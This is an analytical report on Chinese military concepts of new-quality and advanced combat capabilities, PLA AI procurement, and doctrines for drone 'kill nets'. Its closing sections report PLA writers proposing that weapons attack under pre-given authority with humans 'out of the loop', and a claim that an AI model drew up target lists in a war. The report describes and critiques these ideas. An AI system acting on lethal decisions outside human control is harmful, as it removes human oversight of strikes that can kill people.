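# China's "new-quality combat capabilities" and its unmanned, intelligent forces

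## What does "new-quality combat capabilities" mean, and where did the phrase come from?

"New-quality combat capabilities" (新质战斗力, *xinzhi zhandouli*) is the term Chinese leader Xi Jinping and China's military use for fighting power that comes from new technology, above all artificial intelligence, unmanned systems, and space and cyber forces. It became widely known in March 2024, when Xi paired it with the economic slogan "new-quality productive forces". Since late 2025 the leadership has placed it under a broader term, "advanced combat capabilities".

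The People's Liberation Army (PLA) includes all of China's military services and answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state. The Party commands it through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs. Fravel (2015) explains in *China's New Military Strategy* that the CMC's strategic guideline gives authoritative guidance for everything the PLA does that bears on combat. A set phrase in a speech by Xi or in a Central Committee document therefore works as an order, usually a very short one. Officers, military academics and editors then write essays on what the order means. These essays are not binding, and their interpretations sometimes differ.

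The PLA turned 99 on 1 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's defense chief vows to speed up development of advanced combat capabilities* (2026), so its centenary falls in 2027. The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), the country's programme for 2026 to 2030, requires the PLA to reach its "centenary goal" on schedule. The defence chapters give no number for that goal, but they call for developing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. Mechanization means engines and armour, as in tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them through sensors, networks and data, and intelligentization brings AI into war.

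PLA thinking moved through these stages slowly. Fravel notes that a May 2015 defence white paper confirmed a strategy built around "informationized" local wars. In its 2022 report on China, NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, still put a question mark after "intelligentized war" in a table of Chinese doctrines. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) treats the change as under way. The phrase "new-quality combat capabilities" came into use in the informatized period, and its formal definition still belongs to that period.

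### The words and their translation

In 新质战斗力, 新 means "new" and 质 means "quality", more in the sense of what kind of thing something is than how good it is. 战斗 means "combat", and 力 means "power", "force" or "strength". Hope (2025), who edits the Jamestown Foundation's journal *China Brief*, points out in *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* that the phrase has no settled English translation, and uses "new quality combat forces" as the closest match to the Chinese. Beijing prefers "new combat capabilities", which leaves out 质. Yang (2024), in the Voice of America report *Xi Jinping Sees AI, Unmanned Tech Boosting Military's Capabilities*, used "new quality combat capabilities".

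"Capabilities" is a better translation of 战斗力 than "forces". On 1 August 2025 the Party's main newspaper published a long essay on the phrase, People's Daily's *充分认识新质战斗力的军事革命意义* (2025) (roughly, "Fully understand the military-revolutionary significance of new-quality combat capabilities"). Beijing Normal University's weekly study digest, *理论学习周报* (2025), reprinted it. The essay defines 战斗力 as an army's ability to fight. Chinese has a separate word, 力量, for forces in the sense of units and their equipment.

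"New-quality combat capabilities" is easily confused in English translation with a related term, "new-domain, new-quality forces" (新域新质作战力量). A drone unit is a force, and the PLA gains a capability when that unit can find a target and pass it to a missile crew within seconds. In his first recorded use of the phrase, in January 2019, Xi distinguished the two, telling the army to build up "new-type combat forces" and increase the share of "new-quality combat capabilities". The 2019 defence white paper, however, uses a different word for capability (新质作战能力), and *New Quality Combat Forces* (Hope, 2024) could not determine whether this term refers to the same concept.

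### Older than its fame

Versions of the phrase were in use by 2015, though some press coverage in March 2024 treated it as new. The *South China Morning Post* credited its first use to Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, in January 2024. Hope corrected this the next day, citing earlier texts. In June 2015 *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, ran an article on reshaping the "new-quality combat force system" to deal with cyber war. On 29 November 2015 state media carried an explainer saying people were hearing the term more and more often. A *PLA Daily* headline of October 2017 applied it to an army air assault brigade, so by then it covered more than cyber forces. In March 2018 Fang Yongxiang, political commissar of the 81st Army Group, spoke of increasing the proportion of new-quality combat forces (Hope's translation), ten months before Xi gave the army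 almost the same instruction.

The People's Daily essay traces Xi's path to the phrase through five statements. In 2013 he told the army to concentrate on new-type combat forces and to cut its stock of old equipment by a deadline, "emptying the cage" for new birds. The January 2019 instruction, at a CMC work conference, came next. Visiting the Air Force Aviation University in the summer of 2020, he called for faster "incubation and generation" of new-quality combat capabilities. His report to the Party congress in October 2022 asked for a larger share of new-domain, new-quality forces. In March 2024 he told military delegates to the National People's Congress to promote the "efficient fusion and two-way pull" of new-quality productive forces and new-quality combat capabilities. The essay treats all five statements as stages of one idea. That is reasonable as a history of the policy, but it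 misleads about the history of the term, because the 2013 and 2022 statements do not contain the phrase.

It matters because the essay belongs to a series on Xi's "original" and "signature" concepts, and it says that the concept began to take shape in 2013 and that Xi formally put it forward in 2019. This is wrong about the wording, since by November 2015, more than three years before Xi's first recorded use, the phrase was common enough in the state media to need explaining. Hope, citing the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, dates PLA discussion of the idea back decades, though the earliest texts Hope names are from 2015. It is not known who coined the phrase, but Xi can fairly take credit for turning military jargon into an instruction from the top and for linking it to the economy.

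### Rival definitions

Hope gathers the three earlier definitions in the table below. The fourth comes from the text that Beijing Normal University reprinted.

| Date | Publication | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2015 | State media | "System combat capability based on information systems" |
| 2 May 2024 | *PLA Daily* | "Quality" refers to informatized, intelligent and precision combat capabilities |
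| 27 June 2024 | *PLA Daily* | A new form of combat capability that comes from emerging technology and operational concepts |
| 1 August 2025 | *People's Daily* | System combat capability based on information systems, drawing on emerging technology and advanced operational concepts |

The 2025 wording adds the word "advanced" to the opening of the June 2024 definition and joins that opening to the whole of the 2015 definition.

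In the 2015 phrase, "system" (体系) means the entire web of sensors, command posts, communications and weapons. On this view, fighting power comes from how well the web works together, and a better aircraft or tank adds little if nobody can send it targets. The idea is related to what PLA writers call systems confrontation, the belief that wars are contests between such webs. A RAND study of how the PLA means to fight, *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), takes its title from the term.

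The core definition of Xi's "original concept" dates from the time of his predecessor, Hu Jintao. The table in the NIDS report lists combat capability "based on information systems" as the requirement of the Hu years, 2004 to 2012, and *System of Systems Operational Capability* (McCauley, 2013) already described "system of systems operations" as the support for the PLA's planned joint operations.

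The 2025 essay's additions are in its commentary around the definition. It says the traditional concept had three components, which were people, weapons and the allocation of forces, and adds a "new three" of data, algorithms and "cross-domain elements". It never defines the last, but the term seems to cover whatever lets units in different settings, from the seabed to orbit to computer networks, act together. The essay also says that older armies drew their strength from mechanical and chemical energy, while the newer kind draws on data, algorithms and computing power. It describes fighting as moving from land, sea, air and space towards networks, information and the enemy's own thinking, where an attacker can interfere directly with decisions. The supporting technologies it lists are AI, quantum information, hypersonic flight, directed energy (lasers and the like) and work that crosses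 into biology. Its example of what AI would contribute is fairly modest, with machine learning and large-scale data analysis used to follow a battlefield in real time and predict what comes next.

So the emphasis on technology and on the whole system has stayed constant for a decade, while AI has gone from a minor element to a central one. A formula written for networks now has to cover algorithms that help make decisions. The writers do this by saying that "new" marks a sudden change in technology and "quality" a change in the structure of fighting power, but this gives an officer no test for deciding what qualifies. Xi's instruction to raise the proportion of these capabilities implies that they can be counted, yet none of the four definitions supplies a unit of measurement.

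Outside analysts noticed this early. Ying-Yu Lin of Tamkang University in Taiwan told Voice of America in March 2024 that China "cannot clearly point out what its new quality combat capabilities are", as Yang reported, and was still working out how to get them. In the same report, Chung Chieh of the National Policy Foundation in Taipei gave a narrower reading, that Xi seemed to mean intelligent combat capabilities, with AI speeding up each step from finding a target to striking it. The 2025 essay is much longer than anything Lin could have read then, but it does not really answer Lin's complaint. Some of it is about politics, and it puts the Party's absolute leadership over the army first among the conditions for generating the new capabilities, with technology second.

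### From "new-quality" to "advanced"

In the autumn of 2025 the Party put these capabilities under a new heading, "advanced combat capabilities" (先进战斗力). The CCP Central Committee's *中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划的建议* (2025), the Recommendations from which the government drafted the Five-Year Plan, opens its military items with an order to build them faster. The list that follows covers nearly everything an army does. It starts with strategic deterrence; new-domain, new-quality forces; unmanned intelligent forces and the means to counter them; and the upgrading of traditional forces. It then covers data, logistics, weapons, personnel policy, military theory and training.

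Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chair of the CMC and since expelled from the Party, published a commentary on the Recommendations in *People's Daily* on 12 November 2025. Hope quotes him calling for faster construction of advanced combat capabilities and, within that task, for "substantive breakthroughs" in new-quality ones. Zhang thus treated new-quality capabilities as one component of advanced capabilities, though plainly a favoured one. He repeated Xi's 2024 sentence on fusing new-quality capabilities with productive forces. He also complained at length about the army, citing work detached from actual combat, duplicated and fragmented effort, and "two-faced individuals".

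Others related the two terms differently. Hope found that writers in a 2024 Party journal and in *PLA Daily* in December 2025 either equated them or treated new-quality capabilities as representative of advanced ones. The 2024 article also shows that "advanced combat capabilities", like its predecessor, was in use before the leadership promoted it. A *People's Daily* article of 17 November 2025 said that new-quality capabilities "lead and support" the advanced ones, and that the advanced concept puts more emphasis on how effectively an army uses them. Hope calls the exact relationship unclear, which is right as far as the theory goes.

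The National People's Congress adopted the final plan in March 2026, and its section on advanced combat capabilities repeats the Recommendations from five months earlier word for word. New-domain, new-quality forces are one item in a longer list, to be developed "at scale", for real combat and as a system, which supports Zhang's reading of part and whole. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang (2026) compared the plan with the two earlier plans under Xi and found that unmanned and intelligent warfare, the upgrading of traditional forces, data resources and an "intelligentized military system" all appear for the first time. Much of the rest carries over. Tang also takes the plan's separate programme for modernizing military theory as a sign that leaders are dissatisfied with the theory they have. That would help explain why they wanted a term that covers more than technology.

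Dong Jun, the defence minister, used the new heading at the PLA's anniversary reception on 31 July 2026, and Xinhua translated it as "advanced combat capabilities". Long, Yin and Sun (2026) gave the fullest explanation so far on 12 October in *军营理论热点怎么看2026丨怎么看加快先进战斗力建设*, a *PLA Daily* explainer for the ranks. They call advanced combat capability a relative and changing concept, in which all the components of fighting power are renewed and fused. Theory guides its development, technology drives it, the integration of systems supports it, and the quality of personnel is the key. This clearly widens the subject beyond technological warfare. To illustrate the role of theory, they cite J.F.C. Fuller, the British officer whose ideas on tanks were ignored by the British army and used by the German army. To illustrate the quality of personnel, they cite a missile-force sergeant with 24 years' service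 who can work every position on several types of launcher.

Long and colleagues are a little more concrete, naming space, cyberspace, the deep sea and unmanned systems as the fields of new-domain, new-quality forces. Yet their illustration of progress is a group of missiles from the September 2025 parade, and their example of fighting as a system is a stealth drone flying with two types of crewed aircraft. The category's boundary therefore remains loose. They also call "advanced" a relative quality, so the standard rises whenever another country's army improves.

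The explainer never uses the phrase "new-quality combat capabilities". The phrase is also missing from the communiqué of the CCP Central Committee's October 2026 meeting, *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), but so is "advanced combat capabilities". That meeting dealt with Party discipline, and the communiqué gives military modernization a single clause, so the absence of both terms is weak evidence that either has fallen from favour. The 2024 phrase still appears in the National People's Congress plan, one chapter after the section on advanced combat capabilities. That chapter, on joining the army to the civilian economy, keeps Xi's sentence about fusion and two-way pull intact.

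## How is the idea tied to China's civilian economy?

Xi introduced "new-quality productive forces" (新质生产力) in September 2023, on a visit to Heilongjiang in the north-east. He told officials there to pool scientific resources, build up emerging and "future" industries and form the new productive forces faster. "Productive forces" is the Marxist term for the labour, tools and knowledge with which a society produces things. An account by Xinhua on 9 October 2026 gave Xi's definition of the new kind as an advanced productive force that is led by innovation and departs from the traditional path of growth. In this definition, its defining feature is a large rise in total factor productivity, meaning more output from the same labour and capital.

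On the same day, the CCP Central Committee and the State Council published Opinions that turn the slogan into 19 tasks. The industries to be developed include robotics, aerospace and new materials, and, in the longer term, quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied" AI, which controls a physical machine. Many of these could be useful to a military, but the published text never mentions the armed forces or defence. Eighteen days later, a *PLA Daily* commentary, Li Xi'en and Hao Donghong's *敏捷响应加快发展新质战斗力* (2026) (roughly, "Respond nimbly and speed up new-quality combat capabilities"), described the Opinions as an opportunity for military units. The Five-Year Plan covers the military link separately, so the omission does not prove that the economic programme is purely civilian, but a provincial official could carry out all 19 tasks without considering the army.

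Some local governments took the economic slogan to mean only new industries and crowded into fashionable sectors, according to Xinhua, and in March 2024 Xi told them not to neglect or abandon traditional industry. The PLA later made a similar correction when it moved from "new-quality" to "advanced" capabilities, which brought older forces back in. Li and Hao give the example of feeding live target data from drones to existing artillery.

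### Did the army have the idea first?

The military phrase was in print by 2015, eight years before the economic one. Partly because of this, Hope cautiously suggested in March 2024 that military concepts might be shaping how the Party manages the economy. Hope's other reasons were that both slogans stress advanced science, digital efficiency and highly trained people, that Xi heads both the Party and the CMC, and that the Party has been gaining power over the government. Hope thought that military and economic thinking had at least exchanged some ideas, but that any larger claim needed more research.

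The dates are consistent with military influence on the economic concept but do not prove it. A single leader who wanted the same technologies for industry and the army could have produced both slogans independently. A draft, or an economic planner citing the military term, would be better evidence, but Hope has neither. Xinhua traces the economic concept to a changing population, tight resources and reliance on foreigners for core technologies. It mentions no military origin, though an official history written to credit Xi's originality would be unlikely to include one. Someone quite plausibly borrowed the adjective "new-quality" from the military, but there is little evidence so far for the much bigger claim that military thinking shaped the economic policy itself.

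### How the "two-way pull" is supposed to work

When Xi called for the "two-way pull" on 7 March 2024, he also asked for "growth poles" in both fields, but he did not explain the mechanism. The *People's Daily* essay of August 2025 explains it at length, starting from Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator. Engels held that victory by force depends on the production of weapons, which in turn depends on production as a whole. The essay concludes that the level of new-quality productive forces determines the level of new-quality combat capabilities. Industry provides the army with equipment and technology, as well as capable people, ideas about how to fight and a wider choice of means.

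The essay argues that military demand in turn guides and speeds up civilian research, citing another line from Engels, that a technical need in society pushes science forward more than ten universities could. It adds that a stronger army protects the economy while it grows.

This half of the argument is much weaker. Engels's line concerns the needs of society, and an army's needs are only one kind. The essay's historical examples, from stone tools and smelted metal to gunpowder, the steam engine and the tank, all show changes in production leading to changes in war. None shows an army's demand transforming civilian industry. This leaves the "two-way" part of the slogan unsupported, which is odd because such cases are not hard to find elsewhere.

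The essay calls for improving a platform that matches the defence industry's needs with civilian technologies. The army and civilian bodies would share a register of inventions, and national laboratories and large scientific facilities would serve both. The essay also proposes coupling the "industrial chain" to the "combat chain" by linking civilian factories to the arms industry and securing Chinese control of entire supply chains. Universities would train people in unmanned systems and network security, including for a hybrid role called "engineer plus commander". The essay acknowledges that the military and civilian sectors could still do much better at sharing resources and innovating together.

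Li and Hao are blunter about the army's role, writing that some officers and soldiers assume new equipment raises fighting power by itself, while others wait for researchers to finish before doing anything. If that attitude is common, military demand is not doing much to drive research.

### From military-civil fusion to a national system

The Party was trying to join the civilian and defence economies long before it had these slogans. Deng Xiaoping's 1978 policy pushed state arms makers to produce civilian goods, so the defence sector was mainly meant to benefit the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion (军民融合) in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of his defence policy, aiming to open military procurement to civilian firms and give the PLA access to the whole country's technology.

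The term "military-civil fusion" has since faded from public documents. Hope found no mention of it in the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 or in the Party's Recommendations for the next one, which refer to an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Hope quotes the analysts Liza Tobin, Addis Goldman and Katherine Kurata, who describe this as an intensified effort to integrate all the resources available to the state in pursuit of national goals. According to Frohman and Rausch's summary in *China's Sweeping Ambitions for Building World-Class Military Power* (2025), the three analysts hold that fusion survives as a subordinate part of the broader concept. So how often officials use the term would be a poor guide to whether the policy continues.

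Item 55 of the Recommendations covers the national system. According to Hope, it calls for harmonized civilian and military standards and for major infrastructure that "fully incorporates national defense requirements". Common standards would let a commercial component fit a military system without redesign. The infrastructure clause means planners should allow for military use when they design a large project, which is cheaper than adapting it in a crisis. *PLA Daily* applied this idea to digital networks in a September 2026 article on "new infrastructure" as support for combat.

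### Who sells AI to the PLA?

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) provide the best public test of the flow from industry to the military in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used keyword searches and language models to collect 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including autonomous vehicles, virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems. They found 1,560 winners and researched the 338 that had won at least twice, crediting a subsidiary's awards to its parent where the subsidiary named one.

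McFaul and colleagues sorted these 338 suppliers into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors" (companies that do not report state ownership). The table gives their figures for contracts with a published price. The number of state enterprises and the shares are calculated from those figures.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more awards | Value of priced contracts | Share of value | Average contract |
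|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

The newer companies, two-thirds of which were founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But the state conglomerates took most of the money, and eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. The most successful newcomer, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

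"Nontraditional" vendors can also have ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues, who relied on what companies disclose, think many of these vendors have indirect or hidden ones. Sichuan Tengden's sale of its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system. But the company's founder came from a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in it.

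Universities outside the familiar defence schools also win contracts. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with deep military ties, won 114, and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua won seven. East China Normal University won five, including one for software to help unmanned platforms navigate. An Australian register of Chinese universities' defence links rates it as low risk.

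McFaul and colleagues also report that all three groups won just over 60 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and suggest that this challenges the view that state firms face little competition. The comparison is weak evidence for that. The notices name only the three strongest bidders, as the study acknowledges, and the comparison includes only suppliers that had won at least twice. It leaves out the thousands of bidders who won once or never, whose records would show how high the barriers are.

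The study also cannot show whether policy caused any of this. China's technology sector grew enormously over the same years, and some of these companies might have sold to the army without a slogan to encourage them. The PLA did publish more of these notices, rising from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 per cent (the study misprints it as 16).

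The awards offer only limited evidence of influence in the opposite direction, from military demand to civilian research. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million over two years, excluding secret purchases. Orders on that scale can matter a great deal to a small drone company, especially since a public win can lead to unpublished contracts, subsidies and a better reputation, but they could hardly steer a national research effort.

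### The American chips in the system

The National People's Congress plan puts new-quality productive forces in a part headed by self-reliance in science and technology, and the *People's Daily* essay calls for supply chains under Chinese control. Yet the PLA still seeks American computing hardware. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick reported finding hundreds of PLA requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware, published between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, one research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which the United States bars from export to China without a licence. A July 2024 request sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, which would let the unit use American chips without owning them.

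The PLA is adopting language models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. One unit requested a DeepSeek model to use in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles. Civilian laboratories are thus supplying the army, which is one direction of the intended two-way pull. But DeepSeek trained its models on US-designed chips, so the army also indirectly takes on the company's dependence on foreign technology.

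Many of the same procurement documents require domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick do not claim to know how widely the PLA uses American chips. The documents also record requests, which may not have been filled. A later policy brief from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a *New York Times* investigation of 1 June which found that the PLA had kept buying Nvidia chips while using a growing share of Huawei processors. Costello, of the data company WireScreen, found that US export controls had caused friction and shortages but had not stopped the purchases, and that procurement records often described servers containing American processors as "domestic". If that practice is common, official figures for domestic equipment will overstate the PLA's self-reliance.

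Nvidia disputes the importance of these records. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the records show. That is a good argument against the claim that the PLA is training its own frontier models with these purchases, but it does not address the May 2025 request, in which the laboratory wanted to use existing DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures. Sixteen H100s are more than enough to run models of that size, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have already done the training.

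## How are unmanned intelligent forces supposed to win?

"New-quality combat capabilities" is political guidance about which forces to build, and commanders can't use it to plan a battle. The PLA has two working theories of combat for that purpose, system destruction warfare (体系破击战) and multi-domain precision warfare (多域精确作战).

### The working theories

In system destruction warfare, the PLA would win a systems confrontation by breaking the enemy's web of sensors, command posts and weapons while keeping its own working. Engstrom found in Chinese military textbooks and journals that this has replaced annihilating the enemy's forces as the PLA's theory of victory. Planners would target the flow of information, essential capabilities such as command, reconnaissance and firepower, and the physical sites behind them. They would also try to disrupt the timing of the enemy's cycle of finding a target,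 directing an attack, carrying it out and checking the result. An enemy whose web has stopped working "loses the will and ability to resist", according to a 2010 Chinese book that Engstrom quotes.

PLA writers developed this theory by watching two decades of American operations after the Cold War, and it could be carried out without drones, using missiles, jamming or cyber attacks. Engstrom stressed in 2018 that many of the systems involved were still aspirations. But in *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA*, a briefing at the US National Defense University, Wuthnow (2026) judges that the ideas, organization and technology are already in place.

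Multi-domain precision warfare uses better data to carry out system destruction. In a statement in SOFREP's *Army Identifies China's Emerging Precision Attack Strategy*, the intelligence staff of the US Army's training command (TRADOC) said a network using big data and AI would quickly find the weak points in the American system, and forces from several services would then strike them together. Exovera's *PLA Use of Multi Domain Mesh Networks* (2025) adds that the AI would also match each target to the best-placed weapon. The PLA made this its core operational concept in 2021, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Report*, which summarizes TRADOC's *How China Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations*. The name isn't fully settled, since Wuthnow also uses "multi-domain integrated joint ops" for what looks like the same idea.

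Chinese writers themselves connect the slogans to these theories. According to a November 2025 *People's Daily* article that Hope quotes, "advanced combat capabilities" shift the focus from competing weapons to systems confrontation.

The PLA regards its theory as unfinished. New rules on military theory, in effect since 1 March 2026, require research into the "winning mechanisms" of informatized and intelligentized war. Tang's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* cites *PLA Daily* complaints about researchers who set their own agendas, look for quick results and exaggerate them. The officers' articles described below are therefore best read as proposals.

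### What Xi has ordered

In his October 2022 report to the Party congress, Xi told the PLA to speed up the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces, meaning drones, ground robots and uncrewed vessels with some autonomy. On 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, he called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and further work on the military's information network to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He also called for rigorous testing under combat conditions.

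The 2026 wording describes drones as part of a network, which fits the systems theories. The word "gradually" sets no deadline. Neither order explains how such forces would defeat an enemy.

### From a chain to a net

Officers have tried to fill that gap. One of the fullest recent attempts is Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng's *关注无人精确毁伤作战* (roughly, "Unmanned precision-destruction warfare"), published in *PLA Daily* on 29 October 2026. Wang and Yan want drones to be the main force in attacks on command centres, air defences and the enemy's capacity to keep fighting.

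The theory starts from the belief that information now matters more than firepower. A small, accurately aimed charge that hits a radar's antenna can achieve more than a barrage that misses. In *无人化作战中的“小大”之辩* (2026, roughly "Small and large in unmanned warfare"), Li Zuohu and Wang Kui propose judging forces by how accurately they complete their tasks, how well they survive and what they use up, instead of by tonnage, size and total firepower. Zhang Xicheng goes further in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026, roughly "Racing ahead on the intelligent track") and calls data a new type of ammunition.

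A conventional strike runs in a fixed sequence. A scout finds the target, a headquarters decides, a battery fires and someone checks the damage. If the enemy breaks one link, the rest of the sequence stalls. Wang and Yan would replace this "kill chain" with a "kill net", in which many drones can scout, jam or strike and any of them can pass a target to another. Software tracks each target's value, the state of the battle and each drone's condition, and assigns tasks and regroups the drones as things change. When the enemy shoots down a drone or cuts a link, another takes its place while other attacks continue.

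This theory's main weakness is the assumption that the PLA's web can repair itself while the enemy's will collapse. Li and Wang Kui write that small, precise attacks on weak points can bring down an opponent's whole combat structure. An enemy with its own dispersed drones and spare links would be much harder to paralyse, and the war could become the attrition that system destruction is meant to avoid. Wuthnow at least states the condition that one's own system must keep functioning. Neither *PLA Daily* article considers an enemy that can re-form as quickly as the PLA.

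### Cheap drones and crewed partners

A net of this kind needs a lot of drones that commanders are willing to lose. Wang and Yan propose borrowing commercial technology and manufacturing methods, cutting every function except scouting, jamming and striking, and assembling the drones from modules. Commanders would send them into the most dangerous airspace and accept losses to open a way through the defences. Some drones would act as decoys while others attacked from several directions at once.

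But Wang and Yan also want drones that can work in extreme environments, recognize terrain and navigate without outside signals. Each of these features costs money, and they do not explain in the article how a drone can have them all and remain cheap enough to throw away. Falling prices for civilian sensors and chips may help.

Crewed units still fight alongside uncrewed systems. Long and colleagues give the example of a brigade in the 82nd Group Army that pairs Mengshi assault vehicles with uncrewed mine-clearers and reconnaissance drones. The machines detect what the crews cannot see. In drills, they sometimes lead the crewed vehicles, sometimes accompany them, and sometimes operate under the crews' protection. Long and colleagues claim that the brigade now scouts and strikes markedly better, but they give no figures.

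Pairing works only if the partners can keep up with each other. According to an April 2023 article in *PLA Daily*, a ground robot has to match the speed of the vehicles beside it, and a drone has to fly about as fast and as high as the aircraft it supports. The article described the autonomy of unmanned platforms at the time as low.

### "Large-scale, combat-ready, integrated"

Long and colleagues also explain the three requirements in the Five-Year Plan for new-domain, new-quality forces. "Large-scale" (规模化) comes first because, in their view, a new technology in small numbers can impress an enemy but cannot decide a war. They note that the US Space Force expects it may double in size within ten years.

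"Combat-ready" (实战化) means units work out in advance where and how they would use the new equipment, then train against an opponent using real war plans. "Integrated" (体系化) means connecting forces instead of adding platforms one at a time. Zhang Xicheng puts this more harshly, calling smart weapons that lack data links and trained people "technological ornaments".

These demands are sensible, but they conflict. An army that buys drones in bulk before testing them may end up with a large stock of the wrong model. If it waits for a perfect network, it will have few drones to connect. Long and colleagues do not give a number or rank the demands.

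### The $4 million missile

They base their case for cheap drones on the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, they write, and it repeatedly got past defences whose Patriot interceptors cost up to $4 million each. A $4 million interceptor costs 80 to 200 times as much as the drone. If the defenders fire two at each drone, they spend 160 to 400 times the drone's price.

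The comparison assumes the defender has only the most expensive option. A writer in *PLA Daily* had already noted in July 2021 that defenders can choose from a fairly wide range of tools, from sophisticated to simple. If an interceptor drone costing, say, $5,000 can do the job, the defender spends a tenth to a quarter as much as the attacker.

It also leaves out the drones that fail. If only one in ten reaches its target, each hit costs $200,000 to $500,000 in drones alone. And a defender should weigh the cost of a missile against the value of whatever the drone would have hit. Spending $4 million makes sense to save a $100 million radar, but not an empty shed.

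Despite these objections, supply remains a problem for the defender. A country that can build drones faster than its enemy can build interceptors may exhaust the enemy's stock, even if every interception was worth its price. This gives a manufacturing power like China a real advantage, which the cost ratio alone does not measure.

China could also be the side that has to pay for the expensive missiles. The Taiwanese government has proposed a budget that includes more than 200,000 aerial drones and 2,000 uncrewed boats, although the legislature has deadlocked over it. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, judges that the Chinese fleet's defences are designed mainly to stop anti-ship missiles, not small drones. The ships of an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would be costly targets, so the cost advantage that Long and colleagues admire would then be Taiwan's.

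### What the PLA learns from Russia and Iran

Long and colleagues also write that unmanned systems carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions in Ukraine. They introduce the figure with "according to statistics" but name no source, period or side. The closest independent estimate covers equipment losses rather than missions. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London wrote in February 2025 that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. Drones clearly dominate much of the fighting, but the 80 per cent figure is unverified. A count of missions can also mislead, because one drone with a grenade and one long artillery barrage may each count as one mission.

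Long and colleagues draw an organizational lesson from Russia, which announced in November 2025 that it had formed a separate unmanned systems force. They see specialized units as a general trend. PLA soldiers may also be learning from Russia directly. ISW cites a July 2026 report in *The Economist*, based on anonymous sources familiar with European intelligence, that some had trained in drone warfare and urban combat at a Russian army complex near Volgograd. The same month, Chinese state television showed air-defence crews practising against low, slow targets that resembled long-range attack drones.

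ISW expects the PLA to copy Russia only in part, which seems right. Russia has adapted its army to a war of fixed positions and has failed to control the Black Sea. To take Taiwan, the PLA would have to control the strait and move quickly off the beaches, so it has more to learn from Russia's failures at sea than from its trench warfare.

Iran's example supports the case for cheap mass attacks. Long and colleagues draw a list of new rules from it and other recent wars, including that the small can beat the large and that hitting single points can paralyse a whole system. The second of these rules restates the idea of system destruction warfare. Their evidence from Iran shows that drones got through and hit targets, but not that those hits paralysed a system.

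### Who decides to fire?

PLA writers disagree about how much of this people should control. Specialists distinguish a person "in the loop", who approves each step, from one "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. With people "out of the loop", the machine acts by itself. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (2026, roughly "How combat systems are becoming intelligent"), Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng expect armies to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and perhaps eventually "out of the loop". According to Hope, scholars at two PLA institutions wrote in December 2025 that decision-making was already evolving towards the "human-out-of-the-loop" model.

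Unmanned intelligent forces are supposed to win mainly through speed. In *Dominating the Battlefield* (2024), an article from the Chinese navy's newspaper translated by the US Naval War College, Zhao Xiangang and Su Yanqin argue that an important target may appear only briefly, while orders from the rear take time to arrive. They would therefore let a drone find, identify and attack targets under "operational authority given beforehand".

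Zhao and Su's evidence is poor. One example is the American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, but people ordered that strike and flew the drone. The other is a palm-sized "Killer Bee" robot supposedly displayed at a United Nations conference in November 2017. The description closely matches *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film that campaigners against autonomous weapons showed there, so they almost certainly mistook the film's robot for a real one.

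Long and colleagues keep people in charge, at least in principle. They write that the weapon is in front and the person behind it, with human intelligence transplanted into the machine. Yet they also say Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, acted as a "decision-maker" in the war against Iran because it drew up target lists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web.

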